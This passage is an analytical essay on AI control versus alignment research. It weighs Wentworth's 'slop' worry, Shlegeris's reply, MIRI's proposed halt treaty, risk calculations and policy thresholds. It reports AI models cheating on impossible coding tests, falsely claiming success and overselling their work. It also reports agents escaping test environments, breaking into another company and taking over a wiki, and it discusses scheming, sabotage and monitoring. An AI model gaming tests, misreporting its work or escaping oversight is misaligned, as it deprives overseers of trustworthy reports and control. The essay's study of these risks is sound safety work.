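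Wentworth thinks that help is more likely to fail because the AI produces what he calls "slop", research that looks fine at first glance but is wrong, than because a scheming AI sabotages the work. In his scenario, a company builds an AI that greatly speeds up research, and its alignment team uses it to work on superintelligence. The team can't test the AI's solution by building a superintelligence, because a failed test could kill everyone. It wrongly believes it has solved the problem, the company trains much stronger AI, and by the time anyone notices the mistake it is too late.

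Wentworth gives several variations. The team might correctly conclude that its AI isn't scheming, but the AI's research could still be wrong. The team might ask the AI to look for flaws in the AI's own proposal and get reassuring arguments with subtle errors, since convincing a few particular researchers is easier than solving the problem. In other variations, the failure has little to do with the AI, because the company's leaders want only the appearance of safety work, or a large organisation implements a simplified version of a good solution and that version fails.

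Control research might still be valuable if its lessons carried over to stronger AI, but Wentworth doubts that they would. He imagines a reasoning model whose written thoughts are as long as the records of a whole society, too long for anyone to read in full. Some part of the record would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole were well aligned. The words would be a poor guide to what the system did, much as a charity can talk constantly about poverty without reducing it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* supports part of this, arguing that developers have not really faced the problem of overseeing AI smarter than they are, because people can still check current models' work for themselves.

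Wentworth thinks that adding more stages between early AI and superintelligence doesn't help, because each generation then has to get the next one to solve the problem. If there were five such steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, the whole chain would succeed only 59 percent of the time.

He concludes that preventing early scheming removes little of the total risk. This follows if early scheming is a small part of the risk and control does little about the rest.

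### Evidence that AI research can mislead

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have since developed the worry about slop in much more detail. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even if the AI doing the research is not scheming, its work could persuade a company to deploy a dangerous successor.

The company needs to estimate how likely the next model is to scheme. It can't measure this directly, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on deliberately misaligned models, judge how much each result reveals, and then combine them. If ten independent papers each double the odds that the next model is safe, together they raise the odds about a thousandfold. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, they may provide no evidence of safety, even if every experiment was carried out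 correctly.

People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Developers train AI partly on human approval, so the errors that remain are the ones people don't notice. AI also makes mistakes that no person would think to look for, and copies of one model tend to make the same ones. In other sciences, later experiments expose bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and could be wrong about it for decades without disaster. A company that is wrong about a superintelligence may not get the chance to correct its mistake with a later experiment.

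Current models provide some evidence. When developers gave them impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that AIs oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. He saw this mostly on large, difficult tasks that a program can't easily check.

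An AI could be clever enough to transform research and still produce slop, because AI does its best work where people can check the answers. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #189*, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics in one day in October 2026. Developers can reward valid proofs much more reliably than good judgement about superintelligence.

AI is already useful for alignment work whose results can be measured. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports progress on ten known faults that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. It warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise, and it didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. These results mostly don't address Wentworth's worry.

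Slop is clearly a real problem, but the evidence that it is the most likely cause of catastrophe is much weaker. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can catch many of today's errors fairly easily, and a company that knows about the problem might refuse to rely on research it can't check.

### Shlegeris's reply

In a comment on the essay, Shlegeris replied that Wentworth had described control's main limitations reasonably, but he found them a very unconvincing reason to give control less than, say, 20 percent of all safety research effort. Stopping a scheming AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research seemed to him quite robustly good, and he thought people who wanted to ignore the problem should have to explain why. He admitted that he had never justified a figure in detail, partly because that would require forecasting how the development of powerful AI will unfold.

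He also thought Wentworth had defined the field too narrowly. Getting useful research out of a scheming AI counts as control research, although the field had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that was technically simpler. He expected control to reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models too. If so, the benefits of control would fade gradually as models surpassed human level.

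About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found the point they disagree on. Wentworth expects scheming in early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Neither had argued the point in depth, and Wentworth was content not to pursue it further.

The events of 2026 give each of them a little support. The models that broke into other companies were reckless, and investigators found no clear scheming, which fits Wentworth's expectation so far. But his position also depends on scheming being fairly easy to fix if it appears, and Anthropic was slow to diagnose even recklessness that its models did not hide.

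Another reader of Wentworth's essay suggested instead using early systems, if people can keep them under control, to help produce convincing evidence that racing to superintelligence is dangerous. Companies and governments that believed the evidence would be more cautious, and nobody would have to solve the whole alignment problem in a few months. Slop matters less here because a demonstration is easier to check than a theory. Other researchers can rerun an experiment that is supposed to show a model deceiving its developers. But each company may accept the evidence and conclude that it should build superintelligence first, because it trusts itself more than its competitors.

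### A two-stage calculation

A third reader put numbers on Wentworth's model. Let *e* be the chance that early AI causes a catastrophe, and *l* the chance that superintelligence causes one if people get that far. Then:

chance of survival = (1 − e) × (1 − l)

The reader assumed an early risk of 10 percent and a later risk of 99 percent, so the chance of surviving both stages is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9 percent. If another billion dollars roughly halves the odds of failure in whichever stage it goes to, spending it on control would cut the early risk to 5 percent. Spending it on alignment would cut the later risk only to 98 percent, but that doubles the chance of surviving the later stage, from 1 to 2 percent.

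The same calculation gives a very different result if the later risk is 20 percent. Halving the odds of later failure, from 1 to 4 to 1 to 8, then cuts that risk to about 11 percent.

| Where the extra billion goes | Survival if later risk starts at 99% | Survival if later risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.9% | 72% |
| Control | 0.95% | 76% |
| Alignment of later AI | 1.8% | 80% |

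Work on alignment adds eighteen times as much to the chance of survival as the same amount of work on control in the pessimistic case, but only twice as much in the optimistic one. More generally, the benefit of a small amount of work on a stage is proportional to the risk in that stage.

The reader concluded, contrary to Wentworth, that people should spend billions on both. Even in the pessimistic case, control adds 0.05 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving about four million lives at $250 each. The calculation therefore supports Wentworth's view of where the next dollar should go if money is scarce, but it gives no reason to think control is worthless.

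Control does more good in the optimistic case, adding 4 percentage points instead of 0.05, because surviving the early stage is worth much more if people are likely to survive the later one. So someone who is nearly certain that superintelligence will kill everyone should care less about early catastrophes than someone who is fairly hopeful.

All of this assumes that a billion dollars buys equal progress in either field. Control may be cheaper, since its proponents think it needs no fundamental breakthrough, while nobody knows how to align superintelligence. To compete, control would have to be about ten times as productive per dollar as alignment in the pessimistic case and twice as productive in the optimistic one.

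The formula also assumes the stages are independent, so that nothing people do about early AI changes the later risk. This is its least realistic assumption, because the main hope behind control is that safe early systems will help with later ones. Even a small effect on the later risk could change the result. In the pessimistic case, control would be worth as much as the alignment spending if it also lowered the later risk from 99 to 98.1 percent. But its whole benefit would disappear if it raised the later risk from 99 to 99.05 percent, or from 20 to a little over 24 percent in the optimistic case.

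### The case for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute holds something close to the pessimistic case. In *The Problem* (August 2025), the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

MIRI expects human-level AI to become superintelligence quickly. Developers can give an AI more chips far more easily than evolution could give people bigger brains, and an AI that improves AI will get better at improving it. Within about a year, AI went from never beating the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the strongest. If AI gets better at AI research that quickly, it will be both useful and controllable only very briefly, and control will give people very little extra time.

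Critics answer that Go is unusual, because AI spent years around human level in chess, essay writing and coding. If human-level AI lasted even a few years, people would have a great deal of AI labour and much more experience by the time they faced superintelligence, so an argument that leaves those years out skips an important step. Recent forecasts fall between the two positions. The timelines they predict are short enough to make MIRI's worry reasonable, but AI has already been speeding up research for months without becoming superintelligent.

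Besides pointing to the speed of progress, MIRI argues that many of the problems with superintelligence don't appear in AI too weak to be dangerous, so people will have to solve them on the first attempt. Slower progress would give people more time to study weak systems, but they would still have to use AI that can't take over to predict the behavior of AI that can. Critics accept that there will be a step from one to the other but deny that it must go badly. Engineers often rely on machines in conditions they haven't tested, and whether that is foolish depends on how the new conditions differ from the tested ones.

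A scheming AI has an obvious reason to behave well until it can win. It is less clear why a fault that involves no hiding would not show up in weaker systems. MIRI's defenders would say that many things change at once when AI becomes smarter than people, and that developers need to miss only one important change for things to go wrong.

MIRI therefore wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for the time being. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team, contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's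 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in monitored facilities.

The coalition would also ban some AI research, though Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They use an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, after three years, a run at the legal limit could do what once took 27 times as much computing power, and eventually home computers would be dangerous.

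Scher and colleagues reject the plan of using early AI to solve alignment, although they allow that it might work if companies were far more cautious. The first human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and building more capable ones to solve it adds to the danger. The plan also needs AI that is either aligned or controllable, and developers would need good grounds for believing that it was one or the other. They think each is unlikely on its face.

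The halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include a record of solving alignment problems over many years, a scientific consensus about what works, and a single project that the whole world can monitor. The team accepts that the treaty would delay real benefits, give up America's lead, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. It argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies this, so a reader needn't share MIRI's estimate of 90 percent. But at 10 percent, the comparison with other plans matters much more. If careful use of controlled AI could reduce the risk to, say, 3 percent, a treaty that might fail, or that a secret project might evade, would not obviously be safer.

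### Whether control hides the warnings

Some critics think that control makes things worse. *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, an essay from March 2025, argues that society already has many ways to resist a takeover, so a misaligned AI that control stops would usually have been stopped a little later anyway, after doing enough visible damage to frighten people into acting. On this view, control prevents the medium-sized incidents that would serve as warnings, but not the catastrophes that are too large for it to stop. The company that caught the AI would also have every reason to play down the incident and report that its safety systems had worked.

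The essay compares control to a dam that holds back ordinary floods but not the worst ones. Because the dam makes people feel safe, they build houses by the river, and the great flood then does more damage than it would have without the dam. One reader replied that houses already stand by the river, and that letting them flood because of a guess about where other people will build later means knowingly allowing a disaster in order to teach a lesson.

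A longer reply is that control would produce more warnings than it suppresses. If an AI quietly sabotages research or runs unmonitored copies of itself inside a company, the public won't see it, and without control the company probably won't either. Only escape is likely to be visible from outside, and a competent AI would probably avoid killing people until it had a good chance of winning.

The incidents of 2026 are a partial test, and at first they went much as the critics had predicted. According to *Si hasta ahora no te preocupaba la inteligencia artificial*, an opinion piece published in La Nación in August, OpenAI noticed that its agents had escaped from their test environment, fixed the flaw and kept training them without telling the public. The agents soon escaped again, and this time another company discovered them because they had attacked it. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents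 Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI also seems to have waited months to disclose that agents had taken over a German-language wiki. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) complain in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that even OpenAI's announcement at the end of July made the attack on Hugging Face look much less serious than it was.

The public failure had a far larger effect. Babel's *A fear of AI has overshadowed wars in the US* reports that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies afterward signed a statement asking the American government to join an international effort to limit autonomous AI development. A columnist in DT Next's *Loss of control* had met Soares, MIRI's president, in May but thought it premature to write about extinction, and did so only after the attack. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned in a post that AI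 could kill everyone, the post drew more than 150 million views, according to the L.A. Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026). Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* points out that those warnings were predictions, whereas Coxon's came just after documented break-ins.

If better control had stopped the agents in July, much of this would probably not have happened, which supports the objection. But the first escape had no effect because OpenAI kept silent about it. A law requiring companies to report such escapes promptly would have warned the public without an attack on anyone. Existing rules require some of this reporting, but with large gaps. Better monitoring would also have given OpenAI more to report, and investigators could reconstruct the July attack only because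 the agents' transcripts had survived.

Governments responded to demonstrations of ability as well as to damage. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, from June, recounts that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model that spring because of its hacking ability. The head of America's National Security Agency said the model had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The administration set up voluntary reviews of models before release, and later used export controls in a way that forced Anthropic to switch two models off. It took these steps before the attack on Hugging Face, which supports the idea that early systems under control could supply convincing evidence of danger. However, the administration was responding to the threat of hacking, and it is harder to demonstrate that an AI would take over.

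The other half of the worry is that control encourages developers to continue. A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that if researchers learn to get good work out of untrustworthy AI, companies will use the same methods to reach superintelligence sooner. Shlegeris answered that the same objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, and that control was never meant to be a complete plan.

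OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is mixed evidence for this objection. Better containment helped it resume training after its September pause, but it had also continued in the spring, when its safeguards were poor. If a company will continue whether or not its safeguards are good, control mainly reduces the harm. The objection would be stronger at a company whose leaders were close to stopping but decided to continue because they had good control.

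One year's events can't show what people would have done if AI control had been better. They also provide little evidence about a patient schemer, an AI that would try to give no warning until it was too late for the warning to be useful. Such an AI may produce few medium-sized warnings for control to suppress.

### Research spending, thresholds and the date of a halt

If superintelligence is the main danger, alignment should get more money than control, but how much more depends on the size of the later risk. If each doubling of a field's budget cuts the odds of failure in its stage by the same fraction, the best division is in proportion to the risks that remain after the spending. With an early risk of 10 percent and a later risk of 99 percent, control should get about 9 percent of the combined budget. With the same early risk, control's share should be a third if the later risk is 20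 percent, and Shlegeris's 20 percent would be right if the later risk were 40 percent. A field that achieves more with the same money should get a larger share, so someone who thought the later risk was twice the early one could still favour control if control research were more than twice as productive as alignment research.

If slop is the main problem, alignment funding would also have to go mainly to finding ways to tell good research from bad when the answer is not obvious. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having AI work on research projects that people have already finished but it hasn't seen, so that people can compare its conclusions with the known results. They also suggest having one team tell an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. Control researchers already run very similar tests for sabotage. Reviewers who get better at finding planted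 mistakes should get somewhat better at finding unintentional ones, so alignment and control have more in common than the dispute suggests.

Thresholds would change as well. A company would worry less about when a model could directly do terrible harm, and more about when the company starts relying on research its staff can't judge. It could measure this with the same tests, by having reviewers check AI research on questions with known answers. If they missed more than a set share of the serious errors, the company would not use such research to justify training a stronger model. Extra monitoring for sabotage would not be enough after a failed test, since the errors might not be deliberate. The company would have to use people for the work, which is slower, or stop making its AI more capable.

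MIRI thinks the main danger comes later, from superintelligence, but it still wants an early halt. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains AI that can automate AI research, which means at or before the arrival of early transformative AI. A ban on training works only while existing models are harmless. If those models can do AI research, they could keep finding methods that need less computing power. Governments would then have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which is much more intrusive. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research suggests that models are close to this level of ability, and that the treaty as drafted in 2025 may already need stricter rules.

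The case for pausing later, as Larsen and Greenblatt recommend, depends on how much of the safety work done by AI people can rely on. In the earlier example of a six-month pause, the early pause would yield more than the later one if less than about a quarter of the later work were sound. Even this comparison understates the risk of waiting, because it treats bad research as merely wasted, while on Wentworth's account bad research persuades the company to go ahead.

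## What changes if early systems are harmless, or dangerous before they are useful

The early-danger view could also be wrong for reasons unrelated to how much of the risk comes from superintelligence. Early systems might be very capable but never scheme. They might be able to disempower humanity before they can do much for safety. Or AI might change the world only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it. Each possibility undermines a different part of the case for control and early safeguards.

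### The cost of control if nothing is scheming

If early transformative systems turn out not to scheme, some of the effort that companies put into control will have been unnecessary. The easiest part of that effort to measure is computing power. OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. At that ratio, a company with 120 chips would use 100 for the work and 20 for monitoring, losing about a sixth of its AI labour. Its research would slow by less than a sixth, because research also depends on people and experiments.

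Safeguards may do more harm through delay. OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays". It moved safety and alignment work into the secure environments first, which suggests that the new rules had delayed some of that work too. If AI doesn't scheme, those delays leave less time for the remaining problems, such as research that looks sound but isn't. Patients would also wait longer for any medicines AI helped discover, and a careful company might lose its lead to a careless one.

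OpenAI would have needed much of this even if everyone had known that its models weren't scheming, because its pauses followed real escapes by reckless agents. A narrower set of precautions depends on the risk of scheming. For example, a company might have people review work that its monitors had already cleared, or keep a capable model off safety research in case it sabotaged the work.

An invented example shows how unlikely scheming must be before a company can drop such measures. Ordinary monitoring costs $100 million a year and prevents $150 million of damage from accidents and theft, so it is worth having even if there is no risk of scheming. Human review of all important work costs $1 billion a year but prevents only $200 million of ordinary damage, so the risk of scheming has to justify the other $800 million. If a schemer would do $1 trillion of damage and the review would prevent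 half of it, the review is worthwhile whenever the chance of scheming is above 1 in 625. A company could believe that its AI wasn't scheming and still be far from confident enough to stop the review.

Control might also harm the AIs themselves. Forethought's list of possible early changes includes AI systems that people might reasonably see as moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Nobody knows whether early transformative systems will be moral patients. If they are, and they are also harmless, a company that practises control would confine them, read their reasoning and stage false opportunities for them to misbehave because it suspects them of something they never intended. Companies monitor human employees too, but those employees are paid and can resign.

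Logging an AI's actions probably does it very little harm. Repeatedly deceiving it is harder to justify, and gives an honest AI less reason to believe its developers when they tell it the truth. A well-meaning AI might consent to these measures because it understands that people can't verify its aims, but its consent would mean little if its developers had trained it to agree. Alignment training isn't obviously kinder than control, since it changes what an AI wants rather than restricting what it can do.

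### Accidents, theft and misuse

An AI that doesn't scheme can still be dangerous. The Hugging Face agents broke into another company even though METR and Redwood Research found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system to see whether it would have caught the agents. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI built the system already knowing what had happened. The September escape is better evidence. Within 15 minutes, the monitoring flagged a model that had reached the live internet, and a person began reviewing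 the alert three minutes later.

Control also helps when an obedient AI takes orders from the wrong person. A dishonest employee, or an intruder using an employee's account, could tell an agent to collect the company's secrets. OpenAI's monitoring looks for data theft, unauthorised access and destructive behaviour, and may be able to spot them whether the AI or a person had the idea. Giving each agent access only to what it needs also limits what a thief who takes over one agent can reach. Control does far less about customers who misuse a released model, or people who run a model that its developer has published for download.

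If early systems don't scheme, companies should keep the monitoring, isolation and security but could relax the measures meant only for a model that hides its aims and waits for a chance to act on them. They could also use AI much more freely for alignment research, since they would have to check the results for mistakes but not for sabotage. They would still need to watch later systems, which might scheme.

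### Danger before usefulness

The second possibility is much worse. On what Carlsmith calls the "no sweet spot view", by the time AI can radically improve people's ability to deal with dangerous AI, it can already disempower humanity despite their countermeasures. He thinks this could happen, and that AI might even become this dangerous before it becomes that useful.

Danger could come before usefulness because some abilities are easier to train than others. Hacking has a clear test of success, so a model can practise it millions of times with automatic scoring. There is no such test for whether an argument about superintelligence is sound. By December 2026 the best models could break into a hardened test network without help, but they were much worse at open-ended research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers "unambiguously"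 rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced when asked to do such research.

This is only weak evidence that danger comes first. Breaking into a test network falls far short of disempowering humanity, and an AI that can't write a good paper by itself may still help people with safety work in other ways. But dangerous skills seem to be improving faster than some of the skills safety research needs most.

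If AI systems become dangerous before they are useful, a threshold based on usefulness will trigger safeguards too late. Anthropic's threshold for automated research and the threefold mark in Larsen and Greenblatt's roadmap are sensible triggers only if danger begins at about the same point or later.

Imagine a scale of ability on which AI can disempower humanity at 60 and becomes very useful for safety at 100. If ability doubles every four months, the time between the two is:

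4 × log₂(100 / 60) ≈ 2.9 months

A safeguard that is ready on the day AI becomes very useful is therefore almost three months late. If the company tests its models every three months, it could be nearly six months late by the time it learns that a model has crossed the threshold. Even then, it might misread the result, as METR thinks Anthropic may have done with its July models.

Slower progress doesn't necessarily help here. If ability doubles only once a year, AI takes almost nine months to get from 60 to 100, and during that time it could disempower people but do little to help them. On the original view, slowing down at the right moment gives people longer to use AI that is helpful and under control. In this case, slowing down between 60 and 100 would prolong the dangerous period, so they have to stop before 60.

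Companies would therefore have to base the thresholds on direct measures of danger, for instance by testing whether a model can break into well-defended systems, copy itself to other computers or keep running without anyone noticing. OpenAI's threshold for hacking is an example. Companies would also need larger safety margins, because they couldn't count on an AI that had crossed the threshold to help them catch up.

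### Restraint before AI can help

If AI can't safely help with alignment, people have to do the work themselves, and they need AI development to pause until they finish. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Leahy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the plan to use AI to align AI has "an ordering error", because people need aligned AI before they can safely use it for anything so important. The restraint would then have to last much longer. If AI would have made the research five times as fast, two years of work with its help becomes ten years without it.

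Companies have shown some willingness to hold back, though never for anything close to ten years. The Greek technology site InfoCom reported in December that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI has gone further in principle, writing that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

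That is a good rule, but it applies very late if danger comes before usefulness, because an AI that could improve itself without human help would be about as useful as an AI can be. The danger might begin with a much less capable system that is good at hacking and hard to shut down.

Carlsmith accepts that alignment may require a lot of sustained restraint. But he puts a heavy burden of proof on plans that rely only on restraint or only on human research, because long global pauses are hard to achieve and AI may be the most powerful tool people have. He thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI's help before making a serious attempt to use it. This is persuasive if people can make the attempt safely. If AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful, the attempt might itself cause the catastrophe, so a company would need some evidence about which comes first before it tried.

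Other ways to prepare have smaller downsides. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the American government to be able to "pace" AI development if that becomes necessary. The government would specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If AI crossed that threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Because Fist and colleagues aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, they recommend only preparations that would have few downsides, or clear benefits, even if automated research never became dangerous. One example is technology that would let countries that distrust each other check that both were keeping an agreement.

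Control research would still have a purpose, because the ability level at which AI can disempower humanity depends partly on the safeguards. If better safeguards raised that level from 60 to 130 in the example, AI would be both useful and controllable between 100 and 130. With ability doubling every four months, AI would cross that range in about six weeks. That is too short to rely on, but it would be a good time for a pause.

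### When institutions set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues disagree with a different premise. They think how fast people and organisations change will limit the speed at which AI transforms society more than AI progress will. In their essay, they announce STABL, a non-profit research organisation that will study these limits.

They call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously, so they are not arguing that AI is weak or overrated. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had similarly counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects.

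In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues take a position between two groups. One group expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle to change. It includes many AI company CEOs and, to the surprise of Kapoor and colleagues, some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing AI down because they also think its abilities will decide everything. The other group wants to protect existing professions and institutions from AI. Kapoor and colleagues think this group is good at finding the obstacles but too willing to leave them in place.

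Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people predict that superintelligence will quickly cure almost every disease. Others reply that clinical trials would still take years. Suppose a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test. An AI that makes discovery ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 years to 8.2. If regulators also found a safe way to halve the testing time, the total would fall to 4.2. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want people to ask how to make testing faster, for example by doing more of it on computers, rather than stop at the point that trials are slow.

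Kapoor and colleagues argue for resilience because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, a few companies can't keep the world safe by aligning and closely guarding their own models, because somebody will misuse a different one. Society also needs to be able to withstand harm. RAND, the American research organisation, defines resilience in *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. It recommends making resilience the central goal of AI policy because experts disagree so much about AI's risks and rate of progress. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence, but they still want alignment as one part of a broad portfolio.

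A separate RAND report on biological weapons, published in August 2026, recommends nine measures that illustrate what resilience involves. They include screening people who buy materials that could go into a weapon, sharing warning signs between companies and governments, and responding quickly to outbreaks. A lone attacker may give up after failing to get the materials, but a well-funded group might find another way to get them, so the threat of being caught matters more for deterring such a group. None of the measures requires knowing whether an AI was scheming, or even whether AI was involved.

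The argument from slow change is much stronger for hospitals and governments than for AI companies. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's permission to use its newest model for research, and its staff are unusually keen to try. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before covers only that company, so it could be right even if AI were hardly changing anything elsewhere. A misaligned agent inside that company could do harm before society adapted.

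Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does tasks with easily checked results and how well it does open-ended ones, and most tests of progress towards self-improvement use the first kind. The rejected papers support this view. METR's finding is compatible with it, because people at Anthropic could be using AI to work much faster while still making the most important decisions themselves. If AI stays poor at open-ended work, that arrangement might last for years, and the early stage would be longer and safer than recent forecasts suggest.

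Slow institutions are also a problem for the resilience plan, because defences have to go through them too. A small group of attackers can start using a new model the day it comes out, whereas a hospital system may take years to prepare for the attack. RAND warns that some of its nine measures will take years to build, and that several would lose effectiveness if the United States acted alone. Someone who expects institutions to change slowly therefore has a strong reason to start on resilience now.

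### The order of the changes

Kapoor and colleagues focus mainly on how fast change happens. Forethought adds that the order of changes also matters, because narrower kinds of AI may reshape the world before general AI arrives. The people who eventually face the most dangerous systems might have different governments, tools and ideas about AI from people today.

The best preparation depends on which change comes first. If self-improvement begins while the world is much as it is now, Forethought thinks that preparing to automate safety research is especially important, and that a coordinated slowdown may be worth attempting. These are close to the priorities of control researchers. If AI transforms the economy first, people should work on laws for agents about as capable as humans and on keeping power from becoming too concentrated. If AI first changes how people find information and make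 decisions, people should try to make the AI systems used for this trustworthy, and prepare for much more ambitious coordination than is possible now.

Forethought considers two reasons to concentrate on sudden self-improvement anyway. Progress may be too fast for anything else to matter, or safety researchers may be able to do the most good in that situation because nobody else will be paying attention. It finds neither reason very compelling. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, and the AI systems of December 2025 already seemed close to causing important changes. The acceleration METR has found since then makes early self-improvement more plausible, but it was publicly visible, and AI was already a major political issue when METR reported it.

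People may be able to change whether AI becomes useful or dangerous first. They could speed up AI that helps with forecasting, negotiation or checking facts, and put less effort into the abilities that lead most directly to superintelligence. This is one of the few hopeful ideas for a world in which danger comes before usefulness. An AI that was no good at alignment research might still help governments agree on a halt, if it arrived before the dangerous systems. But these tools could mislead people on a huge scale if companies built them badly, which would make agreement harder.

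Forethought also argues that people today should pay particular attention to the earliest changes, because no one else can prepare for those. Later researchers can work on later problems, probably with more help from AI. The exception is anything that takes a long time to build, which includes most of the measures in RAND's plan.

### Four policies across the cases

The table compares the original view with the three alternatives.

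| Case | Control research | Alignment research | Early thresholds | Societal resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early systems are dangerous, but useful under control | Essential | Needed before a handoff; AI can do much of it | Essential, with a safety margin | Limits the damage if control fails |
| Early systems don't scheme | Still useful against recklessness, theft and misuse | Needed for reliability and for later systems | Useful mainly for misuse and hacking | Useful against misuse and accidents |
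| Danger comes before usefulness | Might create a useful range, but can't be the main plan | Urgent, and people must do most of it | Essential, but they must measure danger and lead to a halt | Makes a takeover harder |
| Institutions set the pace | Useful inside AI companies | One defence among several | Useful inside AI companies, less so elsewhere | Central |

The cheaper parts of control, such as monitoring, isolation and strong security, are useful in every row because they protect against reckless systems and thieves as well as scheming AIs. They matter inside AI companies even if the rest of the world changes slowly. Expensive human review is harder to justify unless scheming is a serious possibility. Control research is also of little use in the third row if its main purpose is to get safety work out of AI, because the AI would be too dangerous to use before it was good enough to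 help.

Early thresholds remain fairly reliable if they measure danger. A threshold based on hacking ability makes sense in all four cases, though for different reasons, while one based on research speed can fail badly if AI becomes dangerous before it speeds up research. A company's promised response at the threshold matters just as much. Extra monitoring may be enough on the original view, but only a halt would be enough if AI could already defeat the monitoring and was not yet very useful.

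The main attraction of resilience is that it is useful in every case, whichever forecast is right. But it protects people better against a cyberattack or an epidemic than against an AI that is trying to take over permanently. A government that spent everything on resilience would be poorly prepared if the original view were right. Alignment research is also useful in every case, but researchers would need to work on different things depending on the case. They could rely heavily on AI in the first two cases but would have to work largely without it in the third.

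Fist and colleagues want to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and on most views a country can do that while being cautious about new models. But if AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful, the two policies can conflict, because some existing models might already be close to the dangerous level, and making them more widely available would be a mistake.

### Observations that would tell the cases apart

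The disagreement is largely about what will happen, so evidence should help to resolve it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI risk by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about what AI can currently do, and both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, but the same two questions also distinguish most of the cases in this section.

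Scheming is the hardest to rule out. One well-documented case of a model hiding long-term aims during real work would be strong evidence that early systems can scheme. A clean record is much weaker evidence that they don't, and its strength depends on the quality of the monitoring. Suppose a company starts with a 20 percent chance that its AI is scheming. If its monitoring has a 60 percent chance of catching a schemer within a year, a clean year reduces the chance of scheming to about 9 percent. If the monitoring would catch only 5 percent of schemers, a clean year reduces it only to about 19 percent. Even with the better monitoring, the company would need six clean years to get below the 1 in 625 chance at which it could drop human review in the earlier example, and it would have replaced the model many times by then.

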